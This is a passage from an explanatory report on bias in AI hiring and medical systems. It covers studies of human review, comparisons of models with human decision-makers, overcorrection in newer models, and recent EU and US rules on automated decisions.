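Professionals did not reliably correct bias either. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,400 people in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with fair or biased advice. Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. According to the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024), people overruled the advice in line with their own prejudices, for example by considering some nationalities more reliable than others. A reviewer can therefore let a model's bias through or replace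 it with another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar result from a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, in which risk scores did not make participants' pretrial decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened the racial gap.

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed how its recruiters chose people to contact about 58,765 jobs. They measured

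ratio = P(selected | woman) / P(selected | man)

where 1 means that women and men in the CV database were equally likely to be selected. The ratio was 0.699 for the model's top recommendations and 0.813 when recruiters ignored the model and searched for themselves. When recruiters looked at the recommendations and then searched, it was 0.854. Most of that improvement came from the search, since the ratio was 0.791 for people contacted from the model's list and 0.876 for those whom recruiters found afterwards.

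Review may have worked better in the Danish system because the recruiters were professionals, the site hid names and photographs, and nobody had to choose from the model's list. But recruiters decided when to consult the model, so the jobs in the two groups may have differed. The ratio also compares selections with the whole database, so it does not show whether equally qualified women and men had the same chance of being selected. The study supports letting reviewers look beyond a model's suggestions, but it cannot establish that seeing the suggestions made their choices fairer.

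### Comparing a model with the people it replaces

The most common objection to limits is that people are biased too. Gao and colleagues based their test on a field experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies, and white names received 1.6 percentage points more callbacks. GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap was larger, but GPT-5.4 mini's was 0.14 points in favour of Black names, too small to distinguish from zero. Excluding a model like GPT-5.4 mini could preserve more bias than it prevents. But the finding may not hold in other settings, because Gao and colleagues used one short prompt and accepted only "yes" or "no". Earlier work found gaps of up to 12% in interview rates once prompts included realistic details about the company.

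A comparison should also include the error rate in each group. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) compared a model with radiologists on 666 cases from a chest X-ray collection. The model matched the radiologists' overall accuracy, but its rate of missed disease varied more between groups than theirs did, especially between white men and Black women. The study's p-values, some below 10⁻²⁰⁰, are too small to come from 666 cases alone, so they probably come from resampled data and are poor evidence of the size of the gaps.

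A model can be better on average but worse for one group. Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease, and 100 of them belong to a group that the training data barely cover.

| Who decides | Missed cases, larger group (900) | Missed cases, smaller group (100) | All missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 90 (10%) | 12 (12%) | 102 (10.2%) |
| Model | 72 (8%) | 20 (20%) | 92 (9.2%) |
| Model for the larger group, doctors for the smaller | 72 (8%) | 12 (12%) | 84 (8.4%) |

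If the model replaced the doctors, it would find ten more cases overall but miss eight more in the smaller group, and the gap between groups would grow from 2 points to 12. The fewest cases would be missed if the hospital used the model only for the larger group, but it would then have to treat patients differently by group.

The result also depends on the hospital's mix of patients. If the smaller group makes up a share s of patients with the disease, the model misses (8 + 12s)% of cases and the doctors miss (10 + 2s)%. The model therefore misses fewer cases than the doctors when s is below 0.2 and more when s is above 0.2. At a hospital where s is 0.4, for example, the model misses 12.8% and the doctors 10.8%, so the same model should pass at some hospitals and fail at others. A real comparison would also have to count false alarms.

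Limits can also deny help to people who have no alternative. Without the model, a clinic that has no doctor to read the scans would miss nearly all the cases in the smaller group, instead of 20% of them. A rule written for a city hospital could do great harm there. This is a good reason to judge each limit against the service people would otherwise get. It is a weaker reason for removing limits altogether, because a clinic can use the model while recording its errors by group and sending uncertain cases elsewhere. The objection also fails if the clinic no longer employs a doctor because of the model.

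### Corrections and the choice of standard

Critics also object that developers who try to remove one skew may create another, as seems to have happened with the overrepresentation of women in OLMo 3's stories. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested for gender favoured women, including Claude 3 Haiku by 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training caused the reversal, but they did not test this. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) also found signs of overcorrection. It gave models pairs of equally qualified candidates, so the right response was to abstain. When the résumés stated each candidate's race and gender, the models wrongly preferred white men at a rate of 0.14 and the other groups at an average rate of 0.24.

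A skew against men or white applicants is also a reason to restrict a hiring tool, so these results do not weaken the case for limits. The results mean that an audit has to look for gaps in both directions and that a developer should repeat the audit after every correction.

Auditors also have to decide whether a system should reflect the world as it is or treat groups equally, and people disagree about this. US federal policy treats some corrections for bias as bias themselves. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Its example of ideological bias is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and America's founders, in generated images. The order applies to government purchases and does not ban private companies from correcting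 bias.

The order's example is an error by any factual standard, because records show who these people were. A hiring model that gives identical applications the same answer doesn't contradict any such record. The dispute is harder to resolve when the facts don't determine the answer, as with the sex of an unnamed nurse in a story. The standard should then depend on the system's purpose. An applicant's name isn't evidence of ability, so equal treatment is the better standard for screening résumés. But disease rates differ between groups, and a diagnostic system that ignored those differences could give worse care.

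### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act classes systems used in employment, education and credit assessment as high-risk. Their developers will have to examine training data for biases that could cause discrimination or harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

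The amendment also makes bias easier to measure. The EU AI Act's *Article 4a* allows developers of high-risk systems, in exceptional cases, to process sensitive personal data such as ethnicity where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Without such data, auditors may have to guess people's characteristics. For example, Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender in 2021 so that recruiters could not take it into account, and Kaya and Bogers then had to infer gender from first names.

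The AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and developers must help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this bias is hard to prove, because a court would need to know what the unbiased decision would have been. It is also unclear whether an employer's reviewers must follow the developer's idea of fairness.

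In the United States, the main test of existing discrimination law is the case against Workday. In June 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. The ruling does not establish that the software discriminated. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023.

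California and Colorado both have rules on automated decisions in hiring, lending, housing, education and healthcare that take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they treat human review differently. California's rules apply only when a system substantially replaces human decision-making. A company avoids them if a reviewer understands the output, considers it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' study had the résumés and a free choice, and still mostly followed biased advice, so a reviewer could meet much of this test without correcting anything. Colorado's law also covers systems that only guide or assist a decision, if their influence is more than trivial. People who receive an unfavourable decision are entitled to an explanation of the system's role.

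Colorado's law replaced a broader one that the state repealed in May 2026 before it took effect. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was on hold because Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the earlier law. The detailed rules were still in draft at a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, and for a narrower test of when a system influences a decision. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked Colorado to strengthen the rules.
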